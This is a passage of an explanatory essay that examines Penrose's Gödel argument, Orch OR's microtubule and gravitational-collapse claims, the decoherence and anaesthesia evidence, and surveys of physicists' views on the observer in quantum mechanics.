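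Aaronson thinks this reply changes the subject, because Gödel's theorem is about what an algorithm can do with unlimited time and memory. If the complaint is that the list is too long, Penrose has to show that no *short* program could imitate a mathematician, and nobody knows how to prove anything like that. If the complaint is that the list doesn't understand its answers, Penrose has moved from his own claim, that a computer can't even imitate a mind, towards the position of the philosopher John Searle, who accepts that a computer could imitate one but denies that it would understand anything.

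Computers have since become very good at mathematics. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Some write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. These results don't refute the Gödel argument, which is consistent with an algorithm proving anything that follows from fixed axioms. Language models also aren't "knowably sound", since they sometimes make mathematical mistakes. But their success counts heavily against other views Penrose expressed in 1996. He expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding, and he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could keep up fluent, intelligent conversation. Either computation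 can produce understanding, or a great deal of original mathematics doesn't require it. Both possibilities weaken the case that human mathematicians must be doing something non-computable.

### From mathematics to collapse

Suppose, however, that Penrose is right about mathematicians. Their brains are physical objects, so physics must contain something non-computable. The established laws don't seem to. A computer can follow the equations of Newton, Maxwell and Schrödinger to any precision we like, given enough time. Quantum computers solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones, but they can't solve any that an ordinary computer never could. (Aaronson notes that people often think Penrose regards the brain as a quantum computer, which would be much too weak for his purposes.)

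Adding randomness doesn't help either. A computer with a perfect source of random numbers can produce results that no algorithm would predict, but Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in 1956 that it can't reliably solve any problem that an ordinary computer can't. That leaves Penrose with collapse, the one place where physicists have no agreed law. He proposes that the missing law is non-computable and that the brain uses it.

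A law can be non-computable without involving chance. Penrose illustrated this in *Shadows of the Mind* with a toy universe in which each step depends on whether a certain set of tiles could cover an infinite floor without gaps. The question always has a definite answer, so the toy universe is deterministic. But no algorithm can work out the answer in every case, so no computer could predict this universe indefinitely.

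Penrose concedes that we couldn't establish by direct observation that our universe is non-computable. He compares this with determinism, which nobody has directly observed in Newtonian physics. Physicists tested the theory in other ways and then showed mathematically that it is deterministic. He expects them to test the future theory of collapse and then show that it is non-computable in the same way. This is a reasonable approach once there is a theory to test.

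Aaronson sees no compelling reason to believe in any non-computable physical process. On another occasion, he asked Penrose why the brain should stop at problems that defeat ordinary computers. Penrose conjectured that it could also solve problems that would defeat a computer equipped with an oracle for whether computations stop. This follows from the Gödel argument, because its four steps can be repeated for a computer with an oracle. The conjecture also makes the physics much harder to find.

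### Selection and the Born rule

A mathematician wonders whether a certain computation ever stops. Suppose that ordinary quantum evolution brings her brain into an equal superposition of two answers:

(|"it stops"⟩ + |"it never stops"⟩)/√2

The Born rule gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. If the collapse obeys the rule, then over many repetitions with the same question and the same brain state, she will be wrong half the time. The collapse can help her only if it favours the right answer, which would break the Born rule.

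Her brain could also reach an unequal superposition, with more weight on the right answer. But Schrödinger evolution, which a computer could simulate, would produce those weights, so the non-computable law would contribute nothing. The Born rule applies to each quantum state separately, so anyone who could prepare the same state repeatedly would notice the bias, even if the answers came out half and half over a long list of different questions.

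A biased collapse leads to trouble with relativity. Let Alice be about to raise her arm or keep it still, and suppose that someone has entangled these alternatives with an ammonia molecule in Bob's laboratory, many light-years away:

(|Alice raises arm⟩|up⟩ + |Alice keeps still⟩|down⟩)/√2

Under the Born rule, Bob finds his molecule up half the time, whatever Alice wants. Suppose that by deciding to raise her arm, Alice could increase the chance of that outcome to 90 per cent. With 100 molecules entangled in this way, Bob would find about 90 up instead of about 50 and could tell immediately what she had decided, so a signal would have travelled faster than light.

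Penrose therefore seems to face a dilemma, because a choice that obeys the Born rule is statistically the same as chance, while one that violates it could be used to send signals. He and Hameroff respond by distinguishing two kinds of collapse. In the usual kind, a quantum system becomes entangled with a large, disordered environment before it collapses, and the disorder makes the result random. They propose that a state inside a neuron could stay isolated until it collapses by itself, and that the selection would then be non-computable and not random. Since every laboratory measurement involves the surroundings, physicists would have seen only the random kind.

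This deals with the evidence for the Born rule but not with signalling. Penrose could add that Alice's brain is no longer isolated once it is entangled with Bob's molecule, so the Born rule applies again whenever a signal would otherwise be possible. That is consistent, but it would make the odds of what Alice does depend on whether a molecule light-years away is entangled with her brain. Such a law would need very careful formulation, which Penrose hasn't provided.

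### Is a collapse a choice?

Loewer objects that a collapse doesn't become my choice just because it happens in my brain. A random collapse is as far outside my control as an event determined before I was born. Penrose's non-computable law doesn't obviously change this. In the toy universe, the tiles determine what happens next, and nobody there would be any freer than the inhabitants of a universe that a computer could predict.

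A defender of Hameroff and Penrose could reply that Loewer imagines the agent as separate from the collapse, waiting for its outcome, whereas if conscious moments *are* collapses, the selection is part of what the agent does. That is a fair answer to the complaint about control, but it leaves out the agent's reasons. People normally count an action as their own because it came from what they wanted and believed. Suppose Alice's wants and beliefs give a weight of 0.6 to raising her arm and 0.8 to keeping it still, and she raises it. Her reasons explain the weights but not why she raised her arm this time. Calling the selection non-computable doesn't explain that either, unless the law governing the selection somehow takes her reasons into account.

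Penrose's theory also has a gap on the passive side of consciousness, which concerns why there is any experience at all. Aaronson finds a computer with an oracle just as robotic as one without, and doesn't see why a "hardware upgrade" for the brain should make consciousness less mysterious. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) also concludes that Penrose's arguments would not resolve the problem of consciousness even if they were correct. Feferman complained that Penrose was replacing "nothing but a computer" with "nothing but sub-atomic physics". Penrose answered that he was counting on the radically new theory he expects to replace quantum mechanics, not on sub-atomic physics as it stands. Hameroff and Penrose go further by making proto-conscious events a basic part of the world, but then experience is an assumption of the theory, so the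 theory can't claim to explain it.

### Why experience is unified

When we talk about the self, we may be asking why a person's experiences form a whole, why each person experiences only one outcome of a measurement, or what makes someone the same person from one year to the next. Penrose has said the most about the first question.

Someone who watches a red ball bounce has a single experience, although different parts of her brain process the ball's colour, shape and movement at slightly different times. Neuroscientists call the question of how this happens the binding problem. Penrose discussed the "oneness" of consciousness in a section of *The Emperor's New Mind* on parallel computers. A parallel computer does many calculations at once, but the calculations remain separate. A single quantum state can contain many activities as the parts of a superposition, and Penrose thought this was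 a better model for the wholeness of a thought. In *Shadows of the Mind* he wrote that a single mind can arise "only if there is some form of quantum coherence" across a good part of the brain.

Entanglement gives this idea a precise meaning. If the brain regions that handle colour and movement are entangled, then unlike the parts of an ordinary network of neurons, neither has a state of its own, and only the two together can be described completely.

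Loewer calls the connection "wishful thinking founded on a pun". A mind is unified because it can combine information from different sources, recall memories, form plans and think of itself as the one who acts. Entanglement doesn't guarantee any of these abilities. Two entangled electrons, for example, don't share a point of view. In the argument about whether independent observers agree, linear evolution left Alice, Bob and the pointer in one entangled state, but nobody would say they had become a single person.

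Penrose wrote "only if", however, so he claimed that coherence is necessary for a unified mind, not that it is sufficient. The examples of the electrons and the observers don't count against that weaker claim. But it needs an argument too, and it isn't obvious why ordinary signals between neurons couldn't unify the mind. Much of the unifying would depend on them anyway, because entanglement alone can't carry information from one place to another. The region that handles colour couldn't use it to send the rest of the brain the information that the ball is red.

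Penrose's theory has the advantage of giving each experience a definite boundary. Ordinary signals link every part of the brain to every other part, and also to the eyes and the outside world, so it is hard to say where one experience stops. If each conscious moment is a single collapse, it includes only what took part in that collapse, though this doesn't show that a collapse involves any experience.

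### Why we experience one outcome

According to Aaronson, Penrose agrees wholeheartedly with Everett that quantum mechanics in its present form implies many worlds. He regards this as so absurd that the theory must be wrong. In his version of the theory, the ammonia pointer collapses almost at once to "UP" or "DOWN", so there is only one reading to see. He therefore doesn't need to give each observer many minds, as Albert and Loewer did.

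Consciousness plays no part in this explanation. The pointer has settled on "UP" long before light from it reaches anyone's eye, and a camera would record the same result. The collapses that Penrose identifies with conscious moments happen later, inside the brain. A person who sees "UP" has therefore not selected it, even if her next action depends on a selection in her brain.

The theory also avoids the superposed experiences that Chalmers and McQueen had to allow. If an experience occurs only when a superposition ends, there may be no experience of the superposition itself. This explains how a single conscious moment could be definite, but for experience to be definite all the time, collapses must happen often enough to keep up with changes in what we see and hear. Whether they do is a question about the biology of neurons.

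### What makes someone the same person

Near the beginning of *The Emperor's New Mind*, as Aaronson recounts, Penrose describes a teleportation machine. It scans a traveller's body in complete detail and sends the information by radio to another planet, where a second machine builds an identical body. The operators then destroy the original, which is no longer needed. If a person is just a pattern of information, this is a fast and convenient way to travel, but most of us would feel that we were about to die.

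The problem is worse if the operators forget to destroy the original. Two people then have the same memories and an equal claim to be the traveller, but they are in different places and will soon have different experiences. In a similar puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga, a favourite of Aaronson's, someone threatens to run and torture a thousand copies of an AI, and tells the AI that it should therefore expect to be one of them. It isn't clear how the AI ought to respond.

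Aaronson points out that quantum mechanics offers a way out, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof uses the same linearity as the argument about the pointer. Suppose a machine could copy the state of an ammonia molecule onto a blank one:

|up⟩|blank⟩ → |up⟩|up⟩

|down⟩|blank⟩ → |down⟩|down⟩

If we give it 0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩, linearity requires the result to be

0.6|up⟩|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩|down⟩

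This is an entangled pair. Two proper copies would each be in the original superposition, and multiplying these out gives

0.36|up⟩|up⟩ + 0.48|up⟩|down⟩ + 0.48|down⟩|up⟩ + 0.64|down⟩|down⟩

The molecules in the entangled pair always agree. Proper copies would disagree 46 per cent of the time (twice 0.48²), so the machine has failed.

Physicists *can* transfer a quantum state to a distant place, by a procedure also called teleportation. The sender and receiver must share entanglement beforehand, and the sender must also transmit an ordinary message. The procedure unavoidably destroys the original state. If a person's identity depended on quantum information, she could still travel this way, and no operator would have to decide what to do with the original, because none would remain. Aaronson compares it to flying from Newark to Los Angeles, which doesn't leave a copy of the passenger in Newark.

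This solution requires much less than Penrose's theory. Aaronson notes that a few isolated quantum bits would be enough, without entanglement between neurons or new physics. New physics could even undermine the solution. The proof against copying relies on linear evolution, and it extends to ordinary measurements because they obey the Born rule. If conscious selection broke the Born rule, the proof would no longer apply to brains.

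It is also unclear whether a person's identity depends on quantum information. As far as neuroscientists can tell, the brain stores long-term memories in the strengths of the connections between neurons. This information is classical, so a sufficiently good scanner could copy it without harming the original. A copy of the traveller made this way would have her memories and character and would insist that it was her. The rule against copying quantum states guarantees only that the copy would differ from her in some microscopic details.

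Those details can hardly be what makes her the same person over time, because they keep changing. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that people have perhaps 40 conscious moments a second. If each is a collapse, her brain's quantum state changes abruptly 40 times a second. Something else has to connect these moments into one life. Memory is the obvious candidate, but the scanner could copy her memories. Penrose has described this puzzle but hasn't offered a solution.

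Aaronson suggests testing whether quantum events affect what we do by building a machine that scans a person's brain and predicts which finger she will wiggle three seconds later. If the machine worked reliably, it would refute the idea that a quantum event during those three seconds helps decide which finger she wiggles. He recalled that when he gave the lecture, computers connected to electrodes on the scalp could make such predictions only a small fraction of a second ahead.

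## Evidence from microtubules and anaesthesia

If conscious moments are collapses, as Penrose proposes, the brain must contain something that can stay in a superposition until it collapses by itself. Penrose had no candidate when he wrote *The Emperor's New Mind*. In the early 1990s Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested microtubules, the protein tubes inside neurons. He had been studying them for a decade as possible information processors. The two men named the resulting theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

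The theory makes three claims that need separate evidence: microtubules have a direct role in consciousness, they sustain large quantum superpositions, and gravity makes those superpositions collapse. Microtubules could matter to consciousness for ordinary biological reasons, and they could show quantum effects unrelated to gravity.

### From tubulin to a conscious moment

Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. They hold cells in shape and provide tracks along which other proteins carry cargo. Their walls are made of the protein tubulin, usually stacked in 13 columns. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that each neuron contains about a billion tubulins.

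All plant and animal cells contain microtubules, so the theory has to explain why those in the brain are special. Hameroff and Penrose single out the microtubules in the cell bodies and dendrites, which collect a neuron's incoming signals. Microtubules there are short, point in both directions and form networks, while those in the long output fibres all point the same way. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) adds that gamma waves, a brain rhythm often linked with consciousness, arise when dendrites and cell bodies combine signals. Neurons don't divide, so their microtubules are also unusually stable. Hameroff and Penrose think they can last indefinitely, though *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* describes the stable ones as lasting for hours.

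A conscious moment is supposed to happen as follows:

1. Signals from other neurons set the states of the tubulins. Each tubulin contains rings of atoms whose electron clouds can shift one way or the other, which gives it two states, like a bit in a computer.
2. The electron clouds enter a superposition of both positions. The superposition spreads by entanglement along the microtubule, and perhaps into neighbouring neurons through small channels that connect them. It evolves by the Schrödinger equation, as in a quantum computer.
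3. An electron cloud that shifts by a nanometre pulls nearby atomic nuclei with it by a few femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre). The two parts of the superposition therefore have slightly different arrangements of mass, and Penrose's energy E_G grows as more tubulins join in.
4. After a time of about ħ/E_G the superposition collapses to one pattern of tubulin states. This is the conscious moment, and the selected pattern affects whether the neuron fires.

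Hameroff and Penrose call a collapse "orchestrated" if the superposition carries organised information from the signals reaching the neuron and stays isolated from its random surroundings until it collapses.

In early versions of the theory, the whole protein changed shape. Critics objected that this would take too much energy and produce too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, and said their old illustrations had been unintentionally misleading. They now favour magnetic dipoles, which come from the spin of electrons, over the electric ones described above. But they admit that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". This is a serious gap because, in Penrose's theory, a superposition collapses only if its parts have their mass in different places.

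### Twenty billion tubulins

Gamma waves have a frequency of around 40 cycles per second, so Hameroff and Penrose allow 25 milliseconds for a conscious moment. Penrose's formula then requires an energy of

E_G = ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 = 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules

They treat tubulin as a collection of carbon nuclei, each with a mass *m* of 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a radius *a* of 2.5 femtometres. If each nucleus is displaced by about its own size, it contributes roughly

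Gm²/a = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules

Dividing the first energy by the second gives 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,200 carbon atoms, so the collapse requires about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰ because they round more heavily. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, their figure corresponds to 20,000 neurons, which fits common estimates of how many neurons work together as a group in thought.

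### How long could a superposition last in a warm brain?

The calculation assumes that nothing disturbs the tubulins for 25 milliseconds. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* that the surroundings would destroy the superposition almost immediately. For the electrical pull of a nearby ion (a charged atom), he estimated a decoherence time of

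τ ≈ a³√(mkT)/(N g q² s)

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* its mass, *kT* the thermal energy, *N* the number of electron charges *q* in superposition, and *g* the constant in the law of electric force. The important quantity is *s*, the distance between the two positions in the superposition. The larger *s* is, the more the two positions differ in their effect on an ion.

Tegmark considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, in which about a million sodium ions are on both sides of its membrane at once. Collisions with other ions and with water would end this superposition in 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge, which travels along the tube and carries about 1,000 charges. He imagined the kink in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart. That superposition would last 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times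 too short for Orch OR.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, replied that nobody had proposed either superposition. In Orch OR the two positions of each nucleus are only femtometres apart, so the separation *s* should be about ten million times smaller and the decoherence time ten million times longer. They also treated tubulin as a dipole rather than a bare charge, and allowed for water weakening electric forces. With these changes they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

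That is still at least 250 times too short. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, Hagan and colleagues assumed that a gel of another protein, actin, forms around bundles of microtubules and keeps disturbances hundreds of nanometres away. By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose considered predictions about the gel "moot", because they believed experiments had found coherence without it. But without the gel, Hagan and colleagues' estimate doesn't reach 25 milliseconds.

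Hagan and colleagues' choice of *s* is also doubtful. The nuclei move by femtometres, but the electron clouds that move them shift by about a nanometre, and a passing ion responds to the charge of the electrons as well as the nuclei. Putting a nanometre into their formula gives a decoherence time of less than a billionth of a second. Magnetic dipoles would be less affected by electric forces, but then it is unclear what moves the nuclei.

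Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists find in the laboratory. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that this objection gets the temperature regime wrong. Even if the objection is right, it shows only that the formula fails at low temperatures, not that superpositions at body temperature last longer than Tegmark calculated.

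Hameroff and Penrose have since tried to reduce the time a superposition must last. Two quantum oscillations with slightly different frequencies produce a slow beat, as two nearly identical musical notes do. Frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, for example, would give a beat of 40 cycles per second. Conscious moments could follow the beat, while each superposition lasted only 10⁻⁸ seconds. By the formula above, this would require 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, or 5 per cent of the tubulins in a billion neurons.

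The proposal assumes that a superposition lasts much longer than one oscillation, but an oscillation at 10 megahertz takes 10⁻⁷ seconds, ten times as long as the superposition. The microtubules would also have to keep their frequencies steady to within a few parts in a million. Hameroff and Penrose call the idea tentative.

### What the limits on radiation imply

*Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) notes that Diósi's version of gravitational collapse should produce radiation. In 2022, a group including Diósi and Curceanu applied the limits from the Gran Sasso experiment to Orch OR and concluded that the theory is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest kind of gravitational collapse.

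A rough estimate shows why. The figure of 20 billion tubulins treats each nucleus as a sharp ball 2.5 femtometres in radius. The Gran Sasso experiment requires Diósi's theory to spread the mass over at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is more than 20,000 times as far. Two such blurred nuclei, a few femtometres apart, overlap almost completely. For a ball of radius *r* displaced by a much smaller distance *s*, Hagan and colleagues' formula for the energy reduces to

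E ≈ Gm²s²/(2r³)

Each nucleus then contributes about 20 trillion times less energy than before, and a 25-millisecond collapse needs 4 × 10²³ tubulins. A brain with a billion tubulins in each of its 100 billion neurons has about 10²⁰, so a single conscious moment would need the tubulins of 4,000 brains.

Penrose's own version, which he says produces no radiation, has a similar problem. If nuclei in a protein are as spread out as those in germanium (about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres), the same formula gives 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, about as many as three brains contain. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge a "large uncertainty" about how spread out the nuclei are, but their figure of 20 billion tubulins depends on the nuclei being hardly spread out at all.

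They could avoid the problem with a larger displacement. If each half of a tubulin, a ball about 2 nanometres in radius, moved by a tenth of that radius, roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ tubulins would be enough, a tiny fraction of those in the brain. But this would bring back the changes of shape they gave up. It would also make the displacement 80,000 times larger and, by Hagan and colleagues' own formula, the decoherence time 80,000 times shorter. Orch OR needs the displacement to be large for gravity to cause a collapse, but small for the superposition to survive until then.

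### Currents, light and energy in microtubules

Hameroff and Penrose think experiments have superseded the calculations. They rely mainly on work by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which passed alternating current through single microtubules. The tubes conducted much better at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 megahertz, and long tubes conducted better than short ones. Hameroff and Penrose call this "clear evidence" for coherent quantum states at brain temperature.

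If the microtubule measurements hold up, they are clear evidence of resonance, but classical objects resonate too. The coherence time of 10⁻⁴ seconds inferred from a resonance at 10 kilohertz is just the length of one cycle. To find out how long a superposition lasts, an experimenter would have to detect interference between its parts.

Experiments with light come closer to showing a quantum effect. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In superradiance, many molecules share a single quantum of energy and emit it together, faster than one molecule would alone. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues calculated that superradiance should happen in structures of microtubules with more than 100,000 tryptophans (*Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, 2024).

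They tested the idea on smaller systems at room temperature by measuring what share of the absorbed light came back out. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, published in October 2026, sets out the results:

| Sample | Light re-emitted |
|---|---|
| Tryptophan in solution | 12.4 ± 1.1% |
| Separate tubulins | 6.8 ± 0.4% |
| Assembled microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% |

Tubulin clearly becomes brighter when it assembles into microtubules. This could be because tryptophans share energy, but it might also be because the protein changes in a way that stops it from quenching the light. The stronger sign of superradiance is that microtubules are brighter than free tryptophan, but the difference is only about twice the combined uncertainty. Babcock and colleagues modelled the larger structures, where the effect should be strongest, but did not measure them.

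Even if superradiance is the right explanation, this quantum effect ends within billionths of a second and needs ultraviolet light to start. It provides no evidence about gravity, because no appreciable mass is in two places at once. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* itself argues that the next step is to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

*Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* reports a 2023 experiment on how far energy travels from one tryptophan to another. The experimenters added a dye that drains energy from tryptophan and measured how much the dye shortened tryptophan's fluorescence. The energy travelled 6.6 nanometres, a little less than the length of one tubulin. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with the anaesthetic gas isoflurane.

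Anaesthetics do affect energy transfer in microtubules, at least in a test tube. The transfer is quantum mechanical in the sense that most of chemistry is, but it doesn't require a superposition across many tubulins. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, an April 2026 paper sympathetic to the theory, the experimenters attributed the drop to the drugs' effect on the screening of electric forces in the protein. A reduction of 12 to 15 per cent also doesn't obviously explain why a patient loses consciousness altogether.

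### Do anaesthetics work through microtubules?

Anaesthetic gases differ greatly in chemistry, but the more easily one dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This pattern, called the Meyer–Overton correlation, suggests that the gases act in oily pockets inside proteins. Tubulin has such pockets, but so do many other proteins.

Supporters of Orch OR cite computer models in which the effect of eight anaesthetics on vibrations in tubulin matches the drugs' strength. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from April 2026, points out that only models have shown this match so far. It proposes measuring quantum signals in microtubules with several anaesthetics at several doses, to see whether stronger drugs dampen the signals more. The 2023 experiment couldn't show this because it tested only two drugs at one concentration.

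*The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (September 2025) argues that decades of work on receptors and ion channels have failed to explain anaesthesia fully. Microtubules could therefore play a part, but experiments on mutant mice indicate that isoflurane works partly through GABA receptors, which quieten neurons.

Better evidence comes from animals. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex. They counted the reflex as lost if a rat turned on its back did not get up within 30 seconds. After three to six sessions each rat received the drug, and 8 to 11 more sessions followed.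 The experimenters timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer. But every session with the drug came after every session without it, and rats can build up a tolerance to isoflurane. In four rats that had not received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds, though over about 70 days.

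Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most 40 of the 69 seconds. They regard even this as generous, since their estimate of the tolerance effect was not significantly different from zero. But when they left out eight outlying sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was 13 to 43 seconds, so a tolerance effect of 40 seconds could account for nearly all of it. Giving another group of rats dummy injections throughout, on the same schedule, would have shown whether tolerance explained the increase.

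Later work makes it more likely that the effect is real. *Quantum theories of consciousness* says that another study broadly replicated and extended the result with different drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper from the laboratory that did the rat study, describes an experiment in mice as dramatic confirmation.

The evidence from people is weaker. Breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery and had a stronger blood pressure response to the first cut, but they did not need significantly more anaesthetic. These drugs also mostly fail to reach the brain.

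A role for microtubules in anaesthesia therefore looks plausible, but it would not be evidence of quantum effects, let alone of gravitational collapse. Microtubules carry supplies to the synapses, so a gas that interfered with them could disrupt communication between neurons by ordinary means. Khan and colleagues accept that such explanations may fit their result. They argue that it still favours Orch OR, because Orch OR predicted that microtubules would matter and conventional theories of consciousness made no prediction. The point is fair, but it supports the theory only modestly, because any theory that gave microtubules a part in brain function could have made the same prediction.

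Other predictions have less support. Orch OR required microtubules whose tubulins are arranged in a pattern called the A-lattice, but those in mouse brains mostly have the B-lattice. Hameroff and Penrose reply that patches of A-lattice may be enough, and that B-lattices might also work, though less efficiently.

### Consciousness when a superposition forms

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that an experience occurs when a superposition forms, whereas Penrose holds that it occurs when the superposition ends. Hartmut Neven works at Google Quantum AI. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a co-author, had earlier criticised Orch OR.

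The limits on radiation don't affect this proposal, because it doesn't need collapse. It could be true under Everett's many-worlds interpretation. But whether a superposition has formed depends on which property we ask about, so the proposal needs a rule for choosing the property. Penrose's theory has one, since gravity singles out differences in the position of mass.

Neven and colleagues also suggest that the formation of a superposition may be a moment of agency. According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a March 2026 review, their reason is that pleasant feelings tend to go with behaviour that helps us survive, which is hard to explain if organisms are deterministic automata. But superpositions form under the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic.

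Neven and colleagues propose an experiment with xenon, an anaesthetic whose isotopes are chemically almost identical. In an earlier study of mice, isotopes with nuclear spin were less effective than those without it, which suggests that a quantum property of the nucleus affects anaesthesia. Neven's team wants to repeat the test on fruit flies and on brain organoids, small clusters of neurons grown in the laboratory, with enough samples to give a clear answer. According to the March 2026 review, the results were still to come. A positive result would not favour their proposal over Orch OR, because Hameroff and Penrose also suggest that nuclear spins might help to sustain superpositions in the brain.

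## What surveys of physicists and philosophers show

Few physicists say that quantum mechanics needs a conscious observer. In 2025 *Nature* surveyed more than a thousand physicists, and 9 per cent said that an observer must be conscious. Four times as many preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views that goes back to Bohr and Heisenberg. Popular accounts often connect Copenhagen with the observer's mind, so readers can easily mistake its popularity for agreement with Wigner.

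### A questionnaire in Austria

In July 2011 the physicist Anton Zeilinger organised a conference on quantum foundations in Traunkirchen, Austria. The participants received 16 multiple-choice questions, and 33 people, mostly physicists with a few philosophers and mathematicians, handed in answers. Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger (2013) published the results in *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*.

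The question about the observer offered four answers, and people could tick more than one:

- The observer is a complex quantum system.
- The observer should play no fundamental role at all.
- The observer has a fundamental role in applying the formalism, but no special physical role.
- The observer has a special physical role, for example by collapsing the wave function through consciousness. (A wave function is a common mathematical form of a quantum state.)

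The third answer, which 55 per cent ticked, is close to Bohr's position. Schlosshauer and colleagues report that "very few" people ticked the fourth. *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025), a later poll that reused many of the questions, gives the share in the earlier poll as below 10 per cent, or at most three of the 33 people.

Schlosshauer and colleagues also inferred that more than 60 per cent of the participants did not think the observer is a complex quantum system. That doesn't follow, because participants could tick several answers but didn't have to tick every one they agreed with.

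Copenhagen was the favourite interpretation of 42 per cent of respondents, or 14 people. No more than three respondents gave the observer a special physical role, so at least 11 of those 14 did not. Schlosshauer and colleagues say that people misunderstand Copenhagen when they take it to give consciousness a fundamental role.

### *Nature*'s survey

For the centenary of quantum mechanics, *Nature* contacted 15,582 physicists. Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality* (2025) explains that they were researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and people attending a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland. Of those contacted, 1,101 (7 per cent) replied.

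Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025) reports that 36 per cent of respondents preferred Copenhagen, 17 per cent approaches based on information, 15 per cent many worlds and 7 per cent Bohm's theory. Another 4 per cent chose spontaneous collapse, the family of theories that includes Penrose's proposal.

The answers about the observer appear in SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, a blogger's summary of the results:

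| View of the observer | Share |
|---|---|
| There must be an observer, and it must be conscious | 9% |
| There must be an observer, but interaction with a macroscopic environment is enough | 56% |
| No observer is needed | 28% |

A journalist could truthfully report either that 65 per cent of these physicists think quantum mechanics needs an observer or that 84 per cent think it doesn't need a conscious one. Both figures include the middle group, who think an observer is needed but doesn't have to be conscious. For them, the counter in the locked room can make the observation at noon without anybody reading it. This result shows why the blogger finds it misleading to call an environment an "observer".

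Even the 9 per cent may not all agree with Wigner. A QBist, who treats quantum states as personal expectations, could reasonably say that an observer must be conscious without believing that consciousness acts on anything. London and Bauer, as French reads them, could say the same. The figure is therefore best taken as an upper limit on support for the consciousness-collapse thesis among the people who replied.

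Only 24 per cent of respondents were confident that their chosen interpretation was correct. The others regarded theirs as merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances. More than half of the supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation were not very confident in it.

### What a vote for Copenhagen means

In *Nature*'s survey, 36 per cent of respondents (about 396 people) chose the Copenhagen interpretation, and 9 per cent (about 99) said that an observer must be conscious. Even if all 99 chose Copenhagen, about three-quarters of its supporters did not say this.

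Copenhagen supporters' views of the wave function are another reason not to count them as followers of Wigner. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 63 per cent took the wave function to describe knowledge or information, and only 29 per cent took it to be real. If the wave function isn't real, consciousness has no physical collapse to cause, so at least 63 per cent of these supporters could not consistently accept Wigner's thesis.

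Pollsters have also defined the Copenhagen interpretation differently. A recent *Physics Magazine* questionnaire defined it as the view that a wave function collapses to one state when someone measures an object. Jedlička's group defined it as the view that quantum mechanics completely describes the microworld and that measurement is an intervention from the classical world. Bohr, who did not write about collapse, would have been more comfortable with the second definition.

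The people who choose Copenhagen may not accept the whole definition either. In the poll by Jedlička and colleagues, 18 of the 30 people who named an interpretation chose Copenhagen. A separate question was whether the wave function describes reality completely. Of the 36 who answered, more than two-fifths chose neither yes nor no, and more of the rest said no than yes. At most ten people can have said yes, so at least eight Copenhagen supporters did not, although the definition they had endorsed includes completeness.

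The word "observer" seems to put physicists off the Copenhagen interpretation. In *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics*, Sivasundaram and Nielsen (2016) asked physicists who did not favour Copenhagen for their reasons, and most pointed to the role of the observer. They didn't have to say which role they meant, so some may have been rejecting an idea about the observer that most of Copenhagen's supporters also reject.

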